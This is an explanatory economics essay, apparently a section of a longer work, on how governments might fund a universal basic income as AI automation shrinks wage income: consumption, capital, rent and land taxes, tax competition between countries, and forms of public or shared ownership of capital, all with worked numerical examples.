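Employment results look better in smaller trials. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 American pilots since 2017, of which 30 had random assignment and published results on employment. On average, payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest trials, including the one in Texas and Illinois, they lowered it by 3.2 points. The large trials deserve more weight because half of the 30 paid 151 people or fewer, and the typical trial lost over a third of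 its participants before the end.

### Money from outside and money from within

None of these experiments tested a UBI that replaces wages. Recipients in Texas and Illinois knew that the payments would end after three years, so giving up a career for good would have been reckless. The $1,000 a month raised the average household's income by about 40%, and most people could still find work. The trial shows how people respond when they can afford to work a little less, but it provides little evidence about how they would live if nobody would hire them.

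The thousand recipients, scattered across two states, were also too few to affect wages or rents. They spent only about $32 a month more on housing than the comparison group, but landlords had no reason to raise rents when hardly any of their tenants had received a payment. If every tenant had received one, some landlords might have raised them. Similarly, the rise in wages that Korinek and Juelfs predict would appear only if a large part of the workforce received the money. Vivalt and colleagues say that such effects still need study.

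Supporters of cash payments accept this limit too. Landry (2024), who writes from an institution that favours guaranteed income, rejects the common comparison with drug trials, in which success in a small group justifies giving the treatment to everyone. Widerquist (2018) argues that no small experiment could reveal many of a UBI's economic, political and cultural effects, some of which might take a generation to appear. Daruich and Fernandez, in a 2024 paper discussed by Brookings, argue that short trials miss how a generous UBI would affect recipients' children.

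The Kenyan experiment covered whole villages, but donors elsewhere supplied the money, so each $100 gave the area $100 more to spend without taxing anyone there. A national UBI raises each $100 by taxing people in the same economy. If those people would have consumed a third of it and held the rest as cash, giving it to recipients who spend it all adds about $67 to spending in the first round. If they would have invested the rest, the payment adds nothing to total spending, and the extra consumption replaces investment in new machines.

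In Kenya, households outside the programme also received much of their gain through wages. When recipients bought more, shops and workshops paid more to the people who worked in them. In an economy without wages, the extra sales would go to the owners of machines, and the neighbours would get nothing until the government collected its tax and paid them as well.

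## What can be taxed when little income comes from work

A government that wants to pay everyone in an economy without wages to tax has to find another source of revenue. It could tax what people spend, or tax owners on their income and wealth. Some of these taxes discourage investment far more than others, and some are much easier to avoid by moving money abroad.

### How far revenue from work would fall

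In the small economy, a 20% tax on wages raises $120 while sixty people work and $60 after machines replace half of them. The government could charge the remaining workers a higher rate, but they might then work less. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise. Let *s* be the labour share and ε the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises by 1%. Revenue peaks at a tax rate of

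1 ÷ (1 + ε*s*)

and the government then collects *s* ÷ (1 + ε*s*) of output. The table uses ε = 0.5.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

No government would want rates this high, so the last column is a ceiling. That ceiling falls towards zero as the labour share does, whatever the tax rate. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that revenue in dollars could still rise, because AI that cut the labour share to a tenth would probably also make the economy much larger.

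Growth is also the main reason some people think the tax base is safe. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Long (2026) estimates that the labour share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% within one year, or to 21% within ten, before American tax revenue dropped below its 2023 level of roughly $4.7 trillion. On Long's measure, the share has mostly stayed between 57% and 64% since the 1950s. Long expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they have before.

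The ten-year figure offers limited reassurance because it keeps revenue constant only in dollars. With a stable labour share, Long's revenue grows by about 4% a year, which seems to include inflation. After ten years the economy would be nearly 50% larger in dollars, so the same revenue would be about a third smaller as a share of GDP. Pensions, public salaries and a UBI would also cost more by then. However, the calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it adds no tax on the profits that replace the lost wages. It is a good reply to anyone who expects revenue to collapse within a few years, but it doesn't show how to fund a large new payment once wages are a fifth of income.

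### Why tax spending first

Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly with taxes on consumption, such as a value-added tax, because these don't reduce the return on saving. Suppose an owner has $100 and can earn 5% a year. With a 25% tax on purchases, the $100 buys $80 of goods now or $84 of goods next year. The government takes a fifth either way, and waiting still brings 5% more. If the government instead takes 40% of investment income, the $100 buys $100 of goods now or $103 next year, so the return drops from 5% to 3%. After thirty years the owner would have $243 instead of $432. Owners would then have less reason to save, and firms would have less money for new machines.

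A steady consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth. An actual levy would look like confiscation, and investors might expect another. A consumption tax collects the money gradually, as owners spend. Like a levy, though, it would hurt pensioners, who already paid tax on their wages and would pay again when they spend their savings.

A consumption tax need not hurt the poor, even though they spend everything they have, if the government pays the revenue back equally to everyone. In the small economy without wages, suppose the ten owners buy $800 of consumer goods a year and firms invest $200. The table shows how a tax on purchases would divide the consumer goods, valued at their prices before tax.

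| Tax on purchases | Goods for each owner | Goods for each of the other hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80.00 | $0 |
| 25% | $65.45 | $1.45 |
| 100% | $43.64 | $3.64 |
| 300% | $25.45 | $5.45 |
| 900% | $14.55 | $6.55 |

Korinek and Lockwood prove that in an economy without wages, a high enough consumption tax can bring consumption as close to equal as a government wants without discouraging investment. They treat this as a limiting case. At a rate of 900%, people would smuggle, barter and make things at home to avoid the tax. Even a moderate tax encourages some of this behavior, since it makes a dishwasher more expensive but doesn't apply to washing up by hand.

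Realistic rates would be much lower. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of 37.5% would raise as much as all current American taxes. By the same arithmetic, adding a UBI that cost 11% of GDP would raise the rate to about 54%. If evasion kept the rate below what the government needed, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on ordinary investment income. A small one does little damage to saving and still moves money from rich to poor.

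The same reasoning applies to special taxes on AI. Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's chatbot subscription or cleaning robot but exempt firms that use AI to make other goods or services. A tax on business computing would make firms produce less with the same resources, and consumers already pay tax on the finished product.

### When owners stop consuming

A consumption tax raises nothing from owners who don't consume. In the economy without wages, owners could keep sales up by ordering more machines instead of buying things for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood consider the extreme case in which AI systems control all the capital, or a few owners already have everything they want and reinvest the rest. Other people can then share in the output only through a tax on capital itself, including its normal return.

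They compare this to a harvest, because whatever people take this year cannot grow for next year. In their simplest version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future. They put that rate at around 4%. If people are less willing to wait for a larger payment, and capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best tax rate is about 11%. The table applies both tax rates to $1,000 of machines.

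| Annual tax on capital | Paid out in the first year | Paid out twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $48 | $813 |
| 11% | $132 | $492 |

Today's owners do consume, but this situation explains the order of Korinek and Lockwood's advice. Taxing capital heavily while people still own and spend most of the income would needlessly slow growth. If most output stopped reaching people, the same tax would be the main way for them to get any of it.

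### Separating rent from the normal return

Korinek and Lockwood want governments to tax rents wherever they can, now and later. In the small economy, half of the owners' $400 profit is rent, but tax officials see only the total.

Risk makes it hard to tell rents from normal returns. Suppose ten start-ups each invest $100 in an AI project. Nine lose everything and one receives $1,050. Together they have earned only the normal 5% on their $1,000, but the winner, viewed alone, seems to have earned an enormous rent. If the government took half of the winner's $950 gain, the group would get back only $575 and would not invest in such projects again.

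A cash-flow tax avoids this by making the government share the costs as well as the gains. At a rate of 40%, it refunds $40 of every $100 a firm invests and later takes 40% of whatever the investment brings in. If the investment brings in $105, the firm has put in $60 and receives $63, still a 5% return. If it brings in $150, $45 of that is rent, and the government gets $18 of the rent. The nine failed start-ups would receive refunds too. Korinek and Lockwood warn that refunding losses is difficult, because governments usually give less tax relief for losses than they collect on equal gains.

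### How much a government has to capture

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) estimates how productive AI would have to be to fund a UBI of $12,000 a year for every American adult. This would cost about 11% of GDP, much less than the 28% needed to replace all wages after a decade of very fast growth.

In Nayebi's model, machines can do 42% of tasks. AI makes them more productive at those tasks, and this raises the share of national income that goes to capital. Operating costs use up a fraction *c* of that income, and the government captures a fraction Θ of the rest through taxes or public ownership. The payment is affordable if

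Θ × (1 − *c*) × capital share ≥ 11%

Nayebi sets *c* at 60%, based on outside estimates of OpenAI's costs, and uses several countries' corporate tax rates as rough stand-ins for Θ. In the table, a productivity of 1 is the level of automation before AI. The last column follows from the formula above.

| Captured by the government | AI productivity needed | Capital income needed, as a share of GDP |
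|---|---|---|
| 9% (United Arab Emirates) | 7.7 | 306% |
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 | 190% |
| 22% (Norway) | 4.2 | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan) | 3.5 | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 | 83% |

Nayebi concludes that raising American capture from 14.5% to a third would help as much as a large advance in AI, and that raising it further would help less. Under other assumptions about costs, the American threshold ranges from 4.8 to 7.6.

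Capital income cannot exceed GDP, so the first three thresholds are impossible to reach. At the American capture rate and with costs of 60%, the government gets 5.8 cents of each dollar of capital income. Even if owners received all of GDP, the government could pay out only 5.8% of GDP, however good AI became. To pay out 11% of GDP, it would have to raise its capture rate to at least 27.5%.

The 60% deduction is probably too large for a whole economy. Much of what an AI company spends on chips and electricity is income for another firm, which the government can also tax. Without the deduction, a government that captured 14.5% could afford the payment once capital income reached 76% of GDP. These corrections strengthen Nayebi's main point that better AI will not fund a UBI on its own if the government collects too little of the income.

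### The competition dilemma

Exley argues that there will be nothing to tax, because competition between AI-run firms will wipe out their profits. Competition does remove rents, but the money goes elsewhere. Suppose an AI service costs $2 a unit to provide, including the normal return, and people buy 12 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars.

| | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $2 | $7 |
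| Units sold | 10 | 5 |
| Rent | $0 | $25 |
| Value to buyers above what they pay | $50 | $12.50 |
| Units that a payment of $14 buys | 7 | 2 |

The monopolist makes $25 in profit that the government can tax, but buyers lose $37.50 compared with competition. They would still be worse off if the government gave them the whole $25. A 40% tax would give them only $10, and the monopolist would still charge $7.

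Competition therefore makes a UBI cheaper to provide, since a payment of $14 buys more than three times as much. It cannot replace the UBI, because a person with no money cannot buy the service even at $2. It also cannot eliminate all capital income. In the small economy, competition could remove the $200 of rent, but investors would stop replacing worn-out machines if they also lost the $200 normal return. A consumption tax would still collect money from any of that return that owners spent.

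In a version of Nayebi's model with market power, a single AI supplier makes the UBI easier to fund. With American capture, the formula gives a threshold of about 3.4 under monopoly instead of 5.6. The direction of this change is believable, but its size is not, because the calculation assumes that monopoly profit alone equals the whole of GDP. Nayebi doesn't recommend monopoly, and warns that it would leave governments and users dependent on a few suppliers.

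*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into those AI can replace, those who build AI, and those, such as nurses, in neither group. A monopolist charges more for AI, so firms use less of it. This displaces fewer workers into worse-paid tasks, but the economy also produces less.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, when AI first becomes useful, the AI monopolist's profit grows more slowly than the replaced workers' losses. A tax on that profit alone cannot compensate them, so the government also has to tax the engineers who build AI, whose pay is rising. Later the profit outgrows the losses, and a tax on it is enough. The model covers only the transition, since people still build the AI and everyone still has work.

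When AI firms are competitive, the right tax rate on the engineers depends on the government's goal. If it only wants to keep the replaced workers' consumption at its old level, then as the engineers' pay grows, the rate first rises and then falls. If it wants every worker to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising.

Jackson and Kanik find that a government could avoid the costs of monopoly by capping the price at the competitive level or by taxing away all of the monopolist's profit. The cap seems safer, because a firm that keeps none of its profit has no financial reason to prefer either the monopoly price of $7 or the competitive price of $2.

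### Where scarcity income goes

Even when AI firms compete fiercely, they may all need something whose supply is hard to expand. Suppose fifteen firms want ten sites with good power connections, and each could earn $100 a year from a site after paying its other costs. They bid until the sites' owners receive nearly all of the $100. The AI firms then report ordinary profits, so a government that wants to tax AI rents has to look for them in the income from land.

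Land rent is the easiest of these rents to tax without doing harm. If the government takes $80 of the $100, the site is still there and the AI firm pays the same rent as before. A land tax would also recover some of the UBI that goes to landlords through higher rents, which was 40% of the payment in the district with 100 flats.

Energy profits are partly rent and partly an incentive to invest. If a dam produces a unit of electricity for $20 and the most expensive gas plant the grid needs produces one for $60, every producer is paid $60, and the dam's owner earns $40 of rent per unit. A tax on that $40 would not stop the dam from running. But high prices also persuade investors to build new power stations, and a heavy tax on all electricity profits would delay that construction.

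Chips are an even harder case. Korinek and Lockwood think the monopoly profits of computing hardware companies would be good to tax, but some of those profits repay research that might have failed. Rare earths raise the same problem, because the known deposits are fixed but high prices fund the search for new ones. Korinek and Lockwood also list radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can copy.

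Governments have had little reason to distinguish carefully between kinds of capital, because capital as a whole has, by Korinek and Lockwood's estimate, received only about a third of income. If that share doubled, the benefit of distinguishing them well would double too. Until governments can separate land from the buildings and machines on it, the best policy in Korinek and Lockwood's model is to tax the combination more heavily than machines alone.

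### Countries that import their automation

Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. Suppose a local firm replaces a worker who costs $100 with an AI service that costs its foreign supplier $30 to provide. If suppliers compete, the firm pays $30 and the remaining $70 stays in the country as profit or lower prices. A single supplier might charge $95. The firm would still switch to save $5, but the country would lose a $100 wage and have only $5 to tax in its place.

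Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country in this position. The foreign supplier charges each firm a fixed fee for access and a further fee for use, and it typically sets them as high as it can without driving firms back to human workers. In the model, AI changes the country's real income in three ways, which multiply together:

- Production gets cheaper.
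- Access fees mean that fewer firms can survive, so people have fewer products to choose from.
- National income changes as wages fall and fees go abroad.

If cheaper production raised real income by 12%, for example, but the loss of variety lowered it by 5% and the loss of national income lowered it by another 10%, the country would be about 4% poorer than before it had AI. Higher fees don't bring the old jobs back, since a firm that has automated doesn't rehire people until the fees exceed what it saves. Displaced workers can therefore lose from cheap AI and lose again when its price rises. Athey and Scott Morton add that capping only one of the fees would not help much, because the supplier would raise the other.

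Over time, the fees can also change who owns the country's businesses. A 2026 simulation models a country like Britain that buys its AI from a foreign company. Local firms pay the company licence fees, which include pure rent equal to about 13% of national output. The firms deduct the fees from their taxable profits, so ordinary corporate tax collects almost none of the rent. The foreign company spends the rent on shares in local businesses.

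| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI services sold in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on the rent sent abroad, paid out to citizens | 4.0% | 40% |

In this simulation, the robot tax does little because robots earn only a normal return, while the rent comes from the software. If the AI company's pricing power doubles the rent to about a quarter of output, foreign ownership reaches about 80% without a tax, but just over 40% with both the levy and the tax on outgoing rent.

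The government can save the levy's revenue or pay it out. In the simulation, saving it in a public fund raises the government's net wealth from 0.9 to 2.8 years of output. Paying it directly to citizens reduces inequality more but leaves the government with no extra assets.

The 80% figure assumes that the foreign company reinvests all of its rent locally, and the size of that rent is a guess about a mature AI industry. If the company instead took its income home as goods, it would end up owning none of the country's capital, but the country would invest less and its output would be more than a quarter smaller. Competition from free AI models would also prevent the buy-up by eliminating the rent, but this would leave the government with no rent to tax.

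### Capital flight and tax competition

Owners can respond to a tax by moving their money. In the simulation, each percentage point of tax on wealth drives about 2% of household wealth abroad. The AI company can't avoid the levy by moving its servers to another country, because the levy depends on where its customers are. But it can record the licence fee in a low-tax country. When it does this as easily as multinational firms do now, revenue from the combined taxes drops from 7.6% to 5.3% of output, and foreign ownership rises from 34% to 48%.

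Governments collect less tax when they compete for the same companies. Suppose two countries each host a company with $100 of rent, and both tax it at 40%. Each collects $40. If one cuts its rate to 30% and attracts both companies, it collects $60 and the other collects nothing. The other then has good reason to cut its rate to 20%, and the cuts can continue until both collect very little. An agreed minimum rate of 25% would stop the cuts there, and with one company each, both countries would collect $25. Nayebi warns that without such coordination, governments could collect a small share of AI rents even as those rents grew enormously.

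A country acting alone can still tax land and spending, because land cannot be moved abroad and consumers seldom leave. This is another reason to start with those taxes. Neither works as well for a poor country whose people have lost their export jobs, since they have little to spend and their land is not worth much.

A minimum rate also doesn't settle which country gets the money. Nayebi argues that the country where an AI company is based should not have the only claim to its profits, because the company also depends on workers, data, minerals and customers elsewhere. One remedy is to divide the profits among countries by a formula, such as each country's share of sales. If a company made $100 billion in profit worldwide and a fifth of its sales were in one country, that country could tax $20 billion of the profit, wherever the company had recorded it.

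## How owning capital differs from taxing it

Instead of taxing a firm's profits, a government could own part of the firm and collect dividends. A tax and a shareholding can raise the same amount of money, though people often treat them as policies from different economic systems. The important differences are who controls the firm and how the public got its share.

### A tax that pays like a shareholding

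Under the 40% cash-flow tax described earlier, the government bears 40% of a firm's costs and collects 40% of its receipts. A government that buys a 40% share of a $100 project does the same, since it pays $40 at the start and later receives 40% of whatever the project brings in. For a tax rate or share *t*, an investment *I* and receipts *R*, the government's net gain in both cases is

*t* × (*R* − *I*)

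This holds for a silent share, which carries no vote. *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper about oil and mining, also describes two arrangements in which the state pays nothing at the start. With a carried share, the private investor lends the state its $40 and recovers it with interest from the state's part of the receipts. With a free share, the state never pays and collects 40% of any profit, much like a tax on dividends.

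The table shows the government's net gain from a 40% stake in three possible outcomes.

| | Project brings in $150 | Project brings in $105 | Project brings in $40 | Investor's return on the $105 project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow tax with refunds | +$20 | +$2 | −$24 | 5% |
| Silent share, paid in full | +$20 | +$2 | −$24 | 5% |
| Carried share at 5% interest | +$18 | $0 | $0 | 5% |
| Free share | +$20 | +$2 | $0 | 3% |

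The $105 project earns only the normal return of 5%. A free share cuts investors' return to 3%, so they would not build the project. The other three arrangements do not change their return. According to the working paper, a free share also usually costs the state money, because it often has to lower other taxes to attract investors.

Norway both taxes its petroleum industry and owns part of it. The government expects about 521 billion kroner from petroleum in 2026, according to Norsk Petroleum's *The government's revenues*. About 56% of that comes from taxes, and 42% comes from the state's direct stakes in oil and gas fields and its dividends from the oil company Equinor. The combined tax rate on petroleum profits is 78%. Companies pay 22% ordinary tax and then a special tax of 71.8% on what remains, and the state refunds losses at the special rate, according to International Tax Review's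 *Norway proposes cash flow tax on petroleum*. The system is meant to ensure that any project worth building before tax is still worth building after it, according to Norsk Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*.

### Does UBI end in public ownership?

Exley claims that a UBI must end in public ownership, with capitalists owning their firms in name only. This is partly right, because a government that takes 40% of a firm's cash flow, and shares its losses, gets the same income as a 40% owner. But Exley's conclusion follows only if the tax rate is 100%, and a lower rate is enough if owners spend what they keep.

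With a 90% cash-flow tax, an investor puts up $10 of every $100 and still earns 5% on it. At 100%, the investor puts up nothing and has no reason to care what happens to the project. High rates below 100% do harm mainly by discouraging effort that the government cannot see. Suppose an owner could cut a firm's costs by $20, but only through extra work that the owner would not do for less than $5. With a 40% tax the owner keeps $12 of the saving and does the work, but with a 90% tax the owner keeps only $2 and doesn't. The same IMF working paper gives this as one reason governments set taxes on resource rents well below the level that would capture all the rent.

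An economy is capitalist only if private owners hold most of the productive capital. Holding capital involves two rights, one to its income and one to make decisions about it. Under a 60% cash-flow tax, most of the income goes to the public, but private owners still choose the managers, decide what to make and can sell the firm.

Control of capital is the better test of whether an economy is capitalist. A private oil company in Norway keeps 22% of its profit, but it still competes, invests and closes fields to make that 22% as large as possible. By this test, a heavily taxed economy remains capitalist until the rate gets so close to 100% that owners stop trying to increase their profits. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, which proposes leaving advanced AI to companies that anyone can invest in, likewise treats rates near 100% as confiscation but leaves plenty of room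 for redistribution below that.

### What shares bring besides money

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks policies by how much control they give citizens over capital. With a UBI, citizens can influence firms only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A public wealth fund, which holds shares for a population, also lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the firm moves. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives each person a claim on capital, so they can vote and receive dividends without going through the state.

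To show how far control could go, Trammell and Ho imagine kill switches that would let citizens turn off some of the machines, much as workers can go on strike. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and would be dangerous if done badly.

Left-wing critics of UBI care about control for a different reason. The LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* argues that UBI makes the state absorb the social costs of automation while ownership of technology, production and data stays concentrated. This fairly describes a UBI paid from taxes. But owning shares doesn't automatically give the public control, because a public fund with 20% of the votes loses whenever the other 80% vote together.

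Owning shares also exposes the public to falling prices and profits. If dividends pay everyone $12,000 and then drop by 40%, each person's payment falls to $7,200 unless the fund has reserves. A government that pays a UBI from taxes can raise another tax or borrow for a year or two. But that government bears some of the same risk if most of its revenue comes from profits.

When the public owns capital, its income rises as capital income grows. A claim on capital might start out paying the same as a $12,000 UBI. If capital income then grows by 10% a year and the UBI stays fixed, after ten years the UBI will be 39% of what the claim pays. A law that ties the UBI to capital income would prevent this gap.

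On the other hand, shares give a fund a claim only on the firms that issued them. Suppose a fund owns 40% of a firm worth $1,000, and the firm raises another $1,000 by selling new shares. If the fund has already paid out its dividends and can't buy any of the new shares, its stake is still worth $400 but is now only 20% of the firm. Under a 40% cash-flow tax, the government would have contributed $400 to the new investment and kept its claim at 40%. The tax would also apply to firms founded next year.

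### How the public could get the shares

A government that buys shares at the market price doesn't deter investment, but it doesn't capture existing rent either, because the price already includes the value of future rent. In the small economy, firms earn $400 a year, half of it rent, and investors who require a 5% return would value them at $8,000. A government that paid $8,000 for the firms would earn the same 5%. A tax on the rent would raise up to $200 a year without the government buying anything. Buying the firms returns more than 5% only if they do better than the sellers expected, which makes it useful as insurance against AI making capital far more profitable than markets predict.

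A tax paid in shares lets the state acquire capital without buying it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *Sharing the Algorithm* proposes a one-time tax that AI firms would pay in new shares. A firm with 100 shares worth $10 each would issue 25 more to the public, which would then own 20%. The firm's assets would stay the same but be divided among more shares, so each share would be worth $8. Because the firm pays no cash, the tax reaches companies that may not report a profit for years. The paper proposes taxing each firm only once because even a low annual rate could eventually give the state control. At 5% a year, that would take fourteen years.

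A levy on existing firms gives investors no reason to change their plans if they believe it will never happen again. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz would also apply it to firms that become AI firms later, and investors in those firms would know this in advance. Suppose they put $100 into a start-up and need $105 back. If the public will take 20% for free, they will invest only if they expect the start-up to be worth about $131. The levy therefore has the same drawback for new firms as a free share. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect it to reduce investment somewhat but think AI is lucrative enough to withstand it, which they admit is speculative. A government could limit the harm by exempting small firms or by paying for its share of new ones.

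*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that firms hand over 1% to 5% of their equity in return for major research grants, public computing power or government contracts. A firm that finds this too expensive can turn down the help, so the policy should deter little investment, but it would also build a fund slowly.

Expropriation without compensation gives the state everything at once, but it discourages people from building anything new. With full compensation, the state is simply buying the assets. Exley's *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 4* instead predicts that the AI boom will end in a crash and that the government will rescue bankrupt AI companies and banks by turning them into public enterprises. Shares in a bankrupt firm cost almost nothing, and the investors have already lost their money. However, the government has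 to deal with the debts, and it acquires the firms least able to pay a dividend. The lack of dividends matters less to Exley, who wants many of these firms to provide free services.

### Forms of shared ownership

Socialists who wanted to keep markets developed the idea of a social dividend, an equal payment to each person from the returns on publicly or commonly owned assets. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that public enterprises pay citizens whatever profit and rent remained after investment. His first version paid people in proportion to their wages. The economist Abba Lerner made the payment equal so that it would not affect which jobs people chose. Automation provides another reason for equal payments, because people without wages would receive nothing under Lange's first version. Lerner would also have varied the dividend to keep total spending steady, making it negative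 if spending ran too high.

The British economist James Meade thought Britain had nationalised industries the wrong way round after the Second World War. The state controlled them but could not freely use their profits. Meade wanted the state to own shares, pay citizens from the income and leave management alone. His proposal is very close to the silent share.

Louis Kelso, an American lawyer, hoped to spread ownership without taking anything from existing owners. Under his capital credit plan, people borrow to buy newly issued shares, repay the loan out of dividends and then keep the shares. If $10,000 of shares pay 8% a year and the loan costs 4%, the dividends repay it in about eighteen years. If the shares pay only 4%, the dividends cover only the interest and the debt never shrinks. Someone also has to bear the loss if a firm fails before its shareholders repay their loans.

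In 1994 the American economist John Roemer proposed giving every adult an equal number of coupons, which they could use to buy shares in mutual funds but could not exchange for cash. People could switch between funds, and their holdings would return to the state when they died. The philosopher John Rawls favoured a property-owning democracy, though he left the details to others. It would spread wealth and education widely from the start so that fewer people need transfers later.

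Recent UBC plans resemble Roemer's. In Garman's 2025 version, large firms would give some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. A company's contribution would depend on its sales in the country, so it couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters. Governments could also put shares into an account for each person.

Worker shareholding is poorly suited to heavy automation. If a data centre earns $1 billion a year and has fifty employees, sharing its profits with them makes fifty people rich but gives nothing to those who have lost their jobs to automation.

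| Form | Who controls the firms | Who may sell the stake | Who receives the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social dividend (Lange, Lerner) | Public managers | Nobody | Every citizen |
| Silent state shares (Meade) | Managers and private shareholders | The state | Every citizen |
| Capital credit (Kelso) | Shareholders | The holder, after repaying the loan | People who took the credit |
| Coupon shares (Roemer) | Managers, watched by mutual funds | Nobody for cash | Every adult |
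| Property-owning democracy (Rawls) | Many private owners | The owners | The owners |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, or a fund acting for them | Nobody, or holders within limits | Every person |
| Individual accounts | Usually the fund manager | The holder, perhaps after a set age | Account holders |
| Worker shareholding | Managers, with some votes for employees | Depends on the plan | The firm's employees |
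| Full state ownership (Exley) | Managers of competing public firms | The state | Everyone, in cash or free services |

Kelso's plan, most individual accounts and a property-owning democracy are still capitalism as defined here, but with many more people owning capital. Rawls called a property-owning democracy an alternative to capitalism because he associated capitalism with a small class that owned most of the capital. Lange's and Exley's economies are not capitalist, even though their firms compete. Under Meade's plan, the state could own more than half of every firm and still leave control in private hands. Roemer considered his plan a form of socialism, although its firms would seek profit and citizens would hold shares.

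### Which capital would earn the income

A public stake is worth little if it is in the wrong kind of capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that under full automation, nearly all income would go to owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots, rather than owners of AI software. Firms can copy a program almost instantly, but they have to build every machine that runs it. Hardware would therefore be the scarce input that limits growth.

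The complements formula from the discussion of wages shows how this works. Let *K* be the hardware and *S* the thinking that directs it, which people and AI can both supply:

*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.4/*K* + 0.6/*S*)

| Hardware | Thinking by people | Thinking by AI | Output | Hardware's share | AI software's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 100 | 100 | 900 | 217 | 87% | 12% | 1.3% |
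| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 246 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 40% | 54% | 6% |

In the second and third rows, AI software becomes so plentiful that it earns very little. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a token tax, which charges for each unit of text or data an AI model processes, might help for a while but would eventually raise almost nothing.

The last row shows a weakness in the argument. Hardware's share approaches 100% only if software keeps pulling ahead of hardware. But Growiec and colleagues also assume that hardware and total thinking grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case hardware's share settles below 100%. Owners of software could receive a lot of income if they could stop others from copying it. The paper leaves out market power, so it cannot show how much they would receive. Until this is clearer, a public fund would be safer holding shares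 in AI developers as well as in chip makers and data centres.

Growiec and colleagues rank UBC alongside a UBI financed by capital taxes, because both can spread capital income in the same way. Suppose one person owns all the capital and receives $100 a year from it, while another has nothing. A 50% tax that the government pays out equally leaves them with $75 and $25. Moving half of the capital into a fund they own equally gives the same incomes, but it also changes who owns the capital. Growiec and colleagues suspect that owners would try harder to avoid a tax or move their capital abroad, though they call this speculative. They don't estimate how large either policy's effects would be or model how much people would save.

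The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that governments cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue out equally. Owners would keep their machines, as they would under a tax, but they would have to pay before building them, which makes the charge harder to evade.

### How large the fund would have to be

The payment from shared capital depends on four numbers:

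payment per person = public share × return × total capital ÷ population

Paying $12,000 a year to 340 million people costs $4.08 trillion. A fund that can pay out 4% of its value each year, after keeping enough to offset inflation, would need $102 trillion to cover this, or $300,000 per person.

American households had a net worth of $175.3 trillion at the end of 2025, according to FRED's *Households; Net Worth, Level* (2026). The Federal Reserve's broader figure, which includes nonprofit organisations, was $183 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to First Trust's *Factoid* (2026). The fund would therefore need between 56% and 58% of this wealth. Much of it is people's homes, so the fund would need an even larger share of the capital that firms use.

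The table shows how growth and higher returns would reduce the necessary share.

| Total wealth | Public share needed at 4% | Public share needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| $175 trillion (about today's level) | 58% | 29% |
| $350 trillion | 29% | 15% |
| $700 trillion | 15% | 7% |

At today's level of wealth, paying a $12,000 social dividend would require a public fund to own 58% of the country's capital. If that fund used its votes, the economy would no longer be capitalist. If AI quadrupled the country's wealth, the same payment would require a public share of about a seventh, leaving private owners firmly in control. But people would probably expect more than $12,000 by then, and a payment that grew in proportion to wealth would still require 58%.

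If the government saved $1 trillion a year and reinvested a 4% return, the fund would take about 41 years to reach $102 trillion. A tax of around 13% of GDP could fund the same payment from the first year. A government that expects wages to disappear within a decade or two would have to start with taxes, take shares through a levy, or do both.

### Incentives and political control

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialists could not imitate a stock market. Investors who risk their own wealth have a reason to find out which firms deserve capital, and officials who trade on the public's behalf do not. This objection is serious for full state ownership but much weaker for a fund that owns 15% or 30% of each firm, because private investors would still set the share prices and the fund could accept them.

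Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that private investors can also protect the public. If the public holds the same kind of shares as they do, investors who demand dividends for themselves will be demanding them for the public too. The public loses this protection if a company puts its AI business in a subsidiary and gives the public shares only in the subsidiary, because the parent company can then move profits out of it.

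Exley answers the general objection by saying that Amazon and Walmart already use software to plan the movement of millions of products. But these companies buy at market prices and can go bankrupt if they plan badly. Exley's public firms would compete under rules that keep every firm in business, as a sports league keeps every team playing. A firm that can't fail has less reason to control its costs. Software for moving goods also can't be used to decide whether society should build more hospitals or more data centres.

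A government that owns shares in AI companies has a financial reason to regulate them too gently, but so does a government that taxes their profits. If a safety rule cut a company's profits by $1 billion, the government would lose $200 million under either a 20% stake or a 20% profits tax. Shares that carry votes create a new danger, because officials could use those votes to appoint friends or steer investment to their own districts.

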